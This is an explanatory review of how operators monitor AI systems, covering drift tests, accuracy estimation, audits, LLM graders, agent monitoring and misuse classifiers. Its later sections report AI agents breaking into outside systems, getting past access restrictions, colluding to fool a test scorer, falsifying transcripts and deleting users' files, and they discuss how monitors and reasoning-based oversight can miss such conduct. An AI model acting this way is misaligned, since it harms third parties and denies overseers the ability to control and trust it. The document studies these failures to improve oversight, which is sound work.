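When labels are missing, many operators watch the inputs instead. This can raise false alarms, and it can also miss a real fall in accuracy. Suppose a model predicts an infection for every patient with a fever and no infection for everyone else, and reports 90% confidence each time.

| Situation | Patients with fever | Infected, of those with fever | Infected, of those without | Model's error rate |
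|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| More patients with fever | 80% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| A new virus causes some of the fevers | 50% | 70% | 10% | 20% |

A test for changes in a model's inputs can raise a false alarm or miss a fall in accuracy. For example, if a model predicts infections and more patients have a fever, the test raises an alarm even though the model is as accurate as before. If a new virus doubles the error rate but the inputs look the same, the test misses the change. The model's outputs don't show it either, because the model still predicts an infection for half the patients and is still 90% confident.

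Something like the second row has happened in practice. In 2024 Kore and colleagues studied chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. They detected a shift in the images, but the performance of the model that classified them hardly changed.

The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its importance. In the streaming example, one simulated fault left a large share of customers without their profile data, but repairing it would have improved the model very little. A wrong mapping of payment types harmed the model more in the same week. Leest and colleagues write that engineers rely on measures of drift even though these correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance.

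### Testing inputs and outputs for a shift

A two-sample test compares recent data with reference data from a period when the model worked well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time. It measures the share of each sample at or below every possible value and finds the largest gap between the two shares. If 50% of the reference patients were 60 or younger and only 35% of recent patients are, the gap is at least 15 percentage points. An operator who tests many features usually divides the significance level by the number of features. With 34 features, testing each at 5% divided by 34 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

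Images have thousands of pixels, and an operator learns little by testing each one. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared alternatives in a 2019 study that became a common starting point for this work. They altered standard sets of small images by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing most of one class, then tried to detect the change using samples of 10 to 10,000 images. The best method overall ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of an existing classifier's output probabilities. This probably worked well because a classifier's outputs keep what matters for its task and discard most of the rest, but the method misses any change that doesn't affect those outputs.

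The amount of data matters a great deal. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) measured how well a test on 34 features could distinguish between intensive-care records from two hospitals. They compared batches from both hospitals with a reference sample from the first. Their drift score, which appears to be the share of features that differed significantly, had to reach 0.30 to raise an alarm.

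| Patients in a batch | AUC of the score for telling the hospitals apart | Second-hospital batches that raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% |

No batch from the first hospital raised a false alarm. But in batches of 100 patients, the alarm never sounded for the second hospital either, even though the score separated the two hospitals perfectly. The second hospital's average score at that size was 0.15, compared with 0.001 for the first, so a much lower threshold would have worked. Larger batches reveal smaller differences, and the score rises with batch size even when the hospitals being compared stay the same. If an operator had chosen a threshold for batches of 500 and then switched to weekly batches of 100, the alarm would no longer have sounded for the second hospital, and the operator would not have noticed.

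With very large samples, even very small differences can be statistically significant. A gap between two samples of 100 patients has to reach about 19 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, but a gap of 0.6 points is enough with two samples of 100,000. Differences that small are nearly always present, so the operator has to decide how large a gap matters, which the test cannot determine.

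Testing features separately also misses changes in how they occur together. If fever and cough used to occur in the same patients and now occur in different ones, each may be as common as before. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also did not check whether the sepsis model was less accurate at the second hospital, so their analysis shows only that the test can recognize a different group of patients.

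### A simulation with chest X-rays

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of monitoring together. They ran old chest X-rays, 898 from one NHS trust and 564 from another, through two commercial AI products as if the products were in daily use. Some of the authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

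One part of the system ran a CUSUM on the products' reports, so it needed no labels. For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, the researchers estimated how often a product would report it in patients of a given age and sex. One chart then added up evidence that the odds of a positive report had doubled, and another did the same for halving. On the first chart, a positive report adds 0.64 for a patient with an expected chance of 5%, but only 0.36 for one with an expected chance of 40%. An influx of older patients therefore doesn't look like a fault in the product, provided the adjustment for age is right.

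For each finding, the researchers simulated 5,000 histories with no change and set the alarm limits so that about 5% of these histories gave a false alarm. In the real sequence, four findings crossed a limit. One product began to report one finding more often and two others less often, and the second product began to report one finding more often.

These four signals are hard to interpret. Neither vendor updated its product during the study, and the researchers had no labels to check whether the products had become less accurate. They also did not adjust the limits for the number of charts. If each product reported 20 findings, with two charts per finding, the two products would have 80 charts and produce about four false signals by chance. Luis and colleagues accept that some of the signals may be due to chance.

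Another part of the system looked for unusual images, and marked 78 of the 898 from the first trust. Most of these did have something unusual, such as a badly positioned patient or an implant. But the method would have marked some images regardless, because it set its threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores. It is useful for finding bad images, but it cannot show that images have become worse since last year.

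The researchers also tracked how often human readers accepted the products' reports. At each trust, four readers each reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement hardly changed at one trust but rose at the other from about 70% to 83%, based on the fitted trend. The readers may have learned when to rely on the AI, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Agreement alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so an operator who uses it as a stand-in for accuracy could mistake growing carelessness for a better product.

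The study had no planted fault, so it cannot show whether the system would have caught one. The researchers did find a fault in the monitoring itself. The platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the second trust's inputs and outputs were gone by the time the researchers came to extract them.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator can estimate a model's accuracy simply by averaging the model's confidence in its predictions. If the model is 95% confident in 600 predictions and 70% confident in another 400, about 570 of the first group and 280 of the second should be correct, or 85% overall. If the next month's cases are harder, with only 300 predictions at 95% and 700 at 70%, the estimate falls to 77.5%, and the operator learns of the decline before any labels arrive.

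The estimate is only as good as the model's calibration. In the fever example, the model was 90% confident both before and after the new virus appeared, so the estimate would have stayed at 90% while true accuracy fell to 80%. The kidney models at the US veterans' hospitals increasingly overestimated risk, so estimates of their accuracy would also have become worse over time.

Importance weighting instead estimates the error rate from old labelled cases. Suppose the reference data contain 800 younger patients, with an error rate of 5%, and 200 older ones, with an error rate of 20%, so the overall error rate is 8%. If half of this month's patients are older, the operator counts each older reference patient 2.5 times and each younger one 0.625 times. This raises the estimated error rate to 12.5%.

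This works if patients with the same recorded inputs still have the same risk. It fails when the record has changed but the patients have not, as with the streaming service's broken database. Leest and colleagues also tested a method called optimal transport, which assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not. It pairs each current case with a similar old one and uses the old case's label. Its estimate of a performance score from 0 to 1 was off by 0.05 when a simulated database fault had zeroed some customers' activity, but by 0.41 when customers really had become less active, which was far worse than assuming no change.

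*Counterfactual Model Testing*, from the same paper, combines the two ideas by recreating current conditions in old labelled data. For example, if the age field is now missing for 60% of customers, the operator deletes 60% of the ages in the old data and fills the gaps as the live system does. The operator then weights the old data to match the current mix of customers, runs the model on it and compares the predictions with the known labels.

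Leest and colleagues tried this on 15 public datasets with simulated faults. These were the average errors in estimating accuracy on the streaming data when some inputs were missing:

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 13.5 |
| Optimal transport | 6.3 |
| Importance weighting | 4.9 |
| Both changes copied onto old data | 3.0 |

The combined method was usually the best. One exception was loan defaults with missing data, where assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score, a measure of performance, than any method that tried to correct for change.

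In the main experiments, the researchers also specified which faults were present, information that real operators would have to discover. The method's estimates got worse when the researchers withheld some of the faults. In a twelve-week demonstration on the streaming data, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled. No change that the method could copy from the inputs reproduced that drop. The researchers did not establish the cause, but the problem seems to be the same as with the new virus, where people with familiar inputs start to behave differently.

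### Audits by random sampling

An operator can avoid most of these assumptions by paying experts to label a random sample of recent cases. The sample gives a fair estimate of current accuracy whatever has changed, as long as it is random and the experts label it correctly.

Audits matter most when no human sees the ordinary cases. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider letting AI alone report the X-rays it judges normal, which UK rules do not currently allow. Hospitals usually check quality by looking for discrepancies between radiologists' reports, but these X-rays would have no radiologist's report. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of them. They think waiting for reports of harm would probably not be enough, because staff seldom report problems with medical devices.

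Their article is an opinion piece and does not calculate how many X-rays to re-read, but a hypothetical example gives a rough idea. Studies they cite found that AI can detect more than 99% of abnormal X-rays while correctly clearing only 28% to 67% of normal ones. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays a month, of which 4,000 are abnormal, and the AI catches 99% of those and clears half of the 6,000 normal ones. It then reports 3,040 X-rays as normal, of which 40 (1.3%) are abnormal.

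If radiologists re-read 200 of these each month, they will find two or three abnormal ones on average. An alarm set at six abnormal X-rays would go off by chance about one month in twenty. If the AI's sensitivity fell to 97%, it would miss 120 abnormal X-rays a month instead of 40, and the audit would catch this in about four months out of five. With only 50 re-readings and an alarm set at three, it would catch the fall in fewer than one month out of three. A hospital can carry evidence over from month to month by feeding its audit results into a CUSUM, which helps when each sample is small.

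Re-reading also avoids one problem with using outcomes, because treating a patient does not change what an earlier X-ray showed. But radiologists make mistakes too, and they may miss the same subtle cases as the AI. They should probably read the X-ray before they see the AI's report, because some readers in the FAMOS study came to accept the AI's reports readily. Nash and colleagues mention that re-reading could also help radiologists keep their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like, which they might lose if they saw only abnormal ones.

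### Checking language models

A language model's output can seldom be checked against a single correct answer. Two good summaries of a document may have almost no sentences in common, and an accurate answer can be useless to the person who asked. Operators therefore rely mostly on fixed test prompts, human review of sampled conversations, and grading by another model.

Running the same prompts each time makes a change in a system easier to detect. Suppose an operator runs the same 500 prompts every week, and the model passes 80% of them. The next week, 15 prompts that had passed now fail, and 5 that had failed now pass. The pass rate has dropped by only 2 points. If the two weeks had used different prompts, this would be weak evidence of a change, because chance alone typically shifts the difference by 2.5 points. With the same prompts, the operator can look at only the 20 whose results changed.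 If the model's accuracy had stayed the same, the chance that at least 15 of those 20 would change from pass to fail is about 2%. An operator who makes this comparison every week still needs a sequential test, because repeated comparisons raise the chance of a false alarm.

The method assumes that the test prompts resemble what users ask and that test requests get the same service as users' requests. The prompts become less representative as people find new uses for a model. Anthropic's misrouting bug of August 2025 shows how the second assumption can fail. When the bug affected 0.8% of requests to one model, about four of 500 test prompts would have gone to the wrong servers, and some of those would still have got good answers.

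Human review of randomly chosen conversations covers what people actually ask, but it is slow and expensive, and privacy rules may forbid it. Reviewers also need to know the subject, because a fluent wrong answer about tax law looks much like a right one. Ratings and complaints are cheaper to collect, but they come only from users who choose to give them. Users can also like answers that serve them badly, as happened in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT more flattering.

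Many operators use a second language model to grade the first. In the November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, this is the most prominent way of detecting problems in generative AI. It is cheap enough to use on every conversation, but graders also make errors. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had language models choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when neither declared a tie, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and when its verdict changed, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. On a small set of mathematics questions, it misjudged 14 of 20 answers with an ordinary prompt and 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. Current graders are much stronger, but operators would have to measure how much that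 helps on their own traffic.

Even a fairly good grader can distort a trend. Suppose it flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, and 4% of answers are bad. It then flags 8.4% of all answers, more than half of them wrongly. If the share of bad answers doubles to 8%, the flagged share rises only to 11.8%. An operator who knows the grader's error rates can recover the true shares by subtracting 5 points from each flagged share and dividing by 0.85, which gives 4% and 8%.

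The grader can also change. If a new version flags 8% of good answers instead of 5%, the flagged share rises from 8.4% to 11.3%, almost as much as if the model being graded had started giving twice as many bad answers. Operators can guard against this by keeping the same version of the grader and regularly testing it on answers that people have already graded. They must then monitor two models, and they still need people to review a small sample.

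### Evidence from live systems

Most of the experiments in this section used old data or simulated faults, as is typical. Only nine of the 78 approaches and tools in the November 2026 review came with an evaluation in live production, six by industry teams and three by academic teams. Another 24 sources reported evaluations done offline or in controlled conditions, mostly on stored datasets.

Of the 45 sources with no formal evaluation, 42 were from outside the academic literature, mainly websites for monitoring tools. One vendor claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another claims to have monitored more than 10 billion predictions. These figures show that people buy the tools, but not how many faults the tools caught or missed.

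Naveed and colleagues excluded methods that nobody had developed or used in practice, including those tested only on benchmarks. The nine are therefore a share of the approaches with some claim to real use, not of all research on drift. The figure is still low for tools meant to work in production. Even the formal evaluations mostly measured technical performance, such as detection rates and speed, and seldom measured whether monitoring led to better decisions.

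The review also found that monitoring concentrates on what is easy to observe. Shifts in inputs and outputs are among the most commonly monitored properties. Only two of the 94 sources report monitoring concept shift, and 15 name missing or late labels as an obstacle. The new virus in the fever example is a concept shift, and an operator who watched only inputs and outputs would learn of it only when somebody checked the patients.

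## How are AI agents watched for conduct nobody foresaw?

Operators record what an agent does, and people or other models search the records for anything it should not have done. In 2026 this search often came too late. Agents got into other organizations' computer systems, and the company running the agents found out days or months afterwards, in one case only after the victim had announced the attack.

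### Why checking each step is not enough

An operator can mostly grade a chatbot's answers one at a time. An agent may take thousands of steps to finish a task, and a sequence of steps can do harm even if each one looks ordinary. Suppose a company's agent prepares pay reports and also updates the company website. It opens the salary file and makes a chart of salaries by name, both of which the report requires. Then it posts the chart to the website, which it is allowed to update. A check that looks at one step at a time would allow all three, even though together they make everybody's salary public.

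OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. A series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

Long sessions also produce more false alarms. If a check wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000, a session of 2,000 harmless steps has an 86% chance of at least one false alarm. Making the check less sensitive reduces false alarms, but it also means missing more harmful steps. A monitor that covers the whole session can instead assess what the steps are leading to, but it has to process far more text, and the amount grows as the session continues.

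### What operators record and who reads it

The record of tool calls shows every command an agent ran, every page it opened and every file it changed, but not why it did so. Network traffic shows which computers the agent contacted and how much data moved, though a visit to a public page can look much like a visit to a private one. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. This often reveals the purpose of a step, though the model may leave it out.

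Software with fixed rules can check these records for known patterns, such as an agent probing many machines in a short time. For anything subtler, an operator can have a second language model read sessions and pass suspicious ones to staff. OpenAI described its current monitoring in an August 2026 technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its monitors read reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity, and OpenAI aims for them to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

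### Stopping an action or reviewing it later

Some monitors act before an agent takes a step. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a mode in which another model examines any step that needs special permission and then blocks it or asks the user. This can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait, and false alarms take up people's time.

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 sessions a day and 10 of them go wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly pauses 0.5% of the good ones will pause 9 bad sessions and about 500 good ones. Checking all these pauses at ten minutes each takes about 85 hours a day. Since more than 98% of the pauses are false alarms, the people who check them may well start approving everything, as nurses can start to ignore sepsis alerts.

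Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards doesn't interrupt anyone, and reviewers can ask questions nobody had thought of while the agent was running. But they cannot undo what the agent did. OpenAI's long-running model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The contest rules asked for public submissions, but OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model got past the restrictions on outside access and submitted its result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did little harm, though it could have done a lot if the model had leaked a password.

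Late review also causes a problem during training, because an agent that gets the right answer by improper means may earn a reward, and training then makes it more likely to do the same again. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face attack and found that agents had probed the systems around them increasingly often as training went on.

Searching old records is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for past misconduct, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. Such a search is possible only if the records still exist. The chest X-ray platform described earlier deleted its raw data after 30 days, and under that rule OpenAI could not have found in August what its agents had done in June.

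### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents entered several outside systems without permission in June and July 2026. Three of the cases have fairly clear dates:

| System entered | When | Who noticed first | When OpenAI knew | When those affected knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June | OpenAI, in a review of old records | About 11 August, after 54 days | 10 September, after 84 days |
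| Fire statistics of the New South Wales parks service | June | OpenAI, in a review of old records | 29 September, after three to four months | 1 October |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July, nine days after the attack began | By 16 July; OpenAI told it the likely source on 20 July |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI asked an internal model, which it did not intend to release, to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model gained access to non-public parts of the portal, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

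Nobody in Australia seems to have noticed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents the government released in November. OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, 89 days after the breach and five weeks after OpenAI learned of it. Anyone else who found the flaw in the meantime could presumably have used it.

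OpenAI said it spent the month between discovery and warning "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The warning still contained a mistake. It said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's later statement lists credentials among what the model retrieved. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

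The parks service case shows how long such a search can take. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* reports that OpenAI had been running its review for about two months when it became aware of the case in the last days of September. It told the authorities within about two days.

Hugging Face did much better at detection. It caught and contained the attack on its own, reported it to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records.

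OpenAI learned of its part in the attack almost by accident. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's systems. While investigating that activity, which was separate from the attack, staff found Hugging Face credentials that agents had collected. Hugging Face recognized two of them as credentials it had already replaced after the break-in. Without Hugging Face's investigation, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to make the connection.

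Other companies have had delays too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A May case involving Google's Gemini was confirmed only in September.

### Products, tests and training runs

The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches happened during training or testing, when the models ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, but the company had switched off some of its safeguards to measure how well it could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI later repeated that kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its products, and reports that the tendency to attack targets outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. These are OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but they suggest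 that the table is not a record of how its products behave.

Released agents do harm too. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. Such harm is easier to detect than harm done during a training run, because the person who loses the files is likely to notice. An agent in training has no user waiting for the result, and the people it harms may never have heard of the company that runs it.

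### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

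Broken test questions contributed a lot to this. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The makers of the test had not foreseen what very persistent agents would do with a task that had no solution.

The attack also shows a limit of monitoring whole sessions. An agent that only passed on a file or answered another agent's question might have looked fairly harmless, even to a monitor that read everything it did. A monitor would have had to compare many agents' sessions to detect the plan.

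OpenAI's staff and software had detected trouble at least three times before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent's use of the unsanctioned message system and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders correctly traced this to the security test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down a shared service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its security tests on 7 July, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

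People had already seen the warnings, so more sensitive monitors would not have solved this problem. OpenAI lacked a good rule for responding to them. The setting may have made the warnings easy to dismiss, since agents that are supposed to attack software in a test will set off alarms even when they stay within the test's limits. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

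Under OpenAI's new rule, responders are supposed to stop a test after an alarm unless they can show that the alarm is false. In June, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. On 19 July, they began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had taken control of more of OpenAI's machines and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The new rule should bring a pause within about an hour.

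### A model that OpenAI paused in time

OpenAI handled its long-running model better. It first gave the model to a limited group inside the company and monitored its use. When the model began working around restrictions in ways the pre-release tests had not covered, OpenAI withdrew access. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether an automated monitor or a person detected this first.

The company then made four changes:

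- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model further, partly because its models had been worse at remembering instructions during long sessions.
- It added a monitor that reads the session as it develops and can pause it. The user then looks at what happened and decides whether the model should continue.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgment seems too lenient for at least one case, in which the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it was allowed to stop on the machine. The command failed only because it timed out.

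The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the safeguards handle unforeseen conduct, because OpenAI tested them on the same kinds of failure that had prompted it to build them. OpenAI also gives no figures, and the reruns did not always reproduce the original behavior. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, which is better evidence.

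OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The company had concentrated its monitoring on staff who used models for programming and had given research tests less attention. During the attack, it therefore had roughly the right kind of monitor running on other work.

### Written reasoning as a signal

Agents in the Hugging Face attack often wrote plainly about what they were doing. METR found that some agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads reasoning as well as actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible given how explicit the reasoning was, but OpenAI improved its methods after studying this incident, and METR's investigation did not cover the claim.

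Reasoning is still an incomplete signal, because a model can act on something it has not written down. If training penalizes a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitorability of its models' reasoning had decreased, meaning that readers could learn less from it about what the models were doing. A monitor that worked well on last year's model may therefore miss more on this year's. Operators need to retest it with each new model, just as they would a language model that grades another model's answers.

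The other records can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs given to its graders and monitors. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, an operator should keep at least one record that the agent cannot change, and compare the others with it.

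### Searching for conduct that nobody has listed

A monitor that looks for known offenses will tend to miss new ones. One remedy is to look for the effects of misconduct instead. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and to check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong to cause it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's rules for its models. This method would miss conduct that users enjoy, such as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, and it does not work for agents that have no user.

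To catch conduct nobody foresaw, OpenAI plans to add tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task should touch. If an agent uses a decoy password, for example, staff know that something is wrong without guessing what the agent was trying to do. A tripwire only works if the agent comes across it, so an operator has to place many of them and cannot conclude much if none are triggered.

Outside investigators may also see what a company has overlooked or kept to itself. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. Even a short investigation of this kind is expensive. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and had so much to read that it left much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report,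 though METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions.

Sometimes much simpler methods are enough. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a forgotten German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so an alarm on the number of edits per day would have caught the agents almost at once, whatever they wrote.

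## How do providers detect people who misuse their systems?

Providers run a cheap automatic check on every conversation, send suspicious ones to a more accurate check, and look for patterns across accounts before a person investigates. Harmful conversations are so rare that even a very good classifier mostly flags harmless ones, and much of the later work consists of sorting these out. A case might go through these steps:

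1. A cheap classifier scores every exchange, meaning a request together with the model's reply.
2. A slower, more accurate model checks the exchanges that the first one flagged. If it agrees, the system can refuse the request or cut off the reply.
3. Software groups the remaining flags by account and over time. It also links accounts that have something in common, such as a payment method.
4. Investigators read the flagged conversations and try to establish what the user was doing.
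5. The provider restricts or bans the accounts, and may warn victims, other companies or the police.

Some cases start with a classifier, and others with tips from partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the company's investigators. The page also says that the investigators' findings are fed back into the classifiers.

### Why most flags are wrong

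Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its first classifier flags 95% of the harmful conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If a person took 15 minutes to review each flag, a day's flags would take about 2,500 hours.

The provider adds a second check with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, about 86 true flags and 100 false ones remain. Now 46% of the flags are right, and reviewing them takes about 46 hours.

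Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent. The 10,000 harmless conversations that reach the second check are unusual, because a classifier has already flagged them as harmful. They might come from a nurse asking about lethal doses or a novelist planning a poisoning. The second check could wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations in general but a much larger share of these.

| Share of the first check's false flags that the second repeats | True flags left | False flags left | Flags that are right |
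|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| 20% | 86 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 100% | 86 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

Shared mistakes about harmful conversations matter much less. The second check misses 10 of the 100 harmful conversations. If those 10 include all 5 that the first check missed, the two together catch 90 instead of 86. So a provider should mainly worry about whether both checks flag the same innocent people. It can measure this by having staff label a sample of the conversations that both flagged.

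### Classifiers that read the model's activity

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first published system of this kind. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples based on a written list of rules, the "constitution". On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, which is a large increase given that nearly all users pass the check.

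In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to run the first check with almost no extra computation. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only this arithmetic. For one model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

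The probe scores a reply while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin innocently, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag the innocent beginning too. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a flag.

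If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. The researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%.

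A provider that handles 10 million exchanges a day, sends 5.5% of them to a second check and flags 0.05% would run 550,000 second checks and raise 5,000 flags a day. The flag rate alone does not show how many of those flags were correct. If only 100 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, at most 2% of the flags could be correct.

Cunningham and colleagues also examined whether the two checks make the same mistakes. On attempts to extract dangerous information, the probe's scores correlated less closely with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe and the classifier worked better. This is good evidence that a probe and a classifier miss different attacks, but it doesn't show whether they raise the same false alarms about harmless conversations, which matters more in the arithmetic above.

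To test the system's protection, the company paid people to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "serious failure" here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious failures | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of requests and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
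| One check of the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage check with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the improvement in protection is less certain. At the failure rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, but about 12% of the time there would be one or none by chance. The final system seems at least as hard to defeat as the others, and nobody in this test found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

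Weapons questions are a fairly easy case because few people have a good reason to ask for the details. Hacking is harder, since those who defend computers ask many of the same questions as those who attack them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to find requests for help with cyberattacks. These are results for the probe they selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they instructed to do the same job:

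| Test data | Probe's error rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long, legitimate conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short requests for help with an attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that become malicious over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Both methods are far more likely to flag a security professional than an ordinary user. The probe wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary requests, which would mean 70,000 false flags in 10 million such requests.

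Together, the probe and the language model had a lower error score than either had alone, though the exact ranking is very uncertain. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. Google has since put probes of this kind into use. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to them, and that it may be impossible to stop such attackers completely.

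### What a pattern across an account adds

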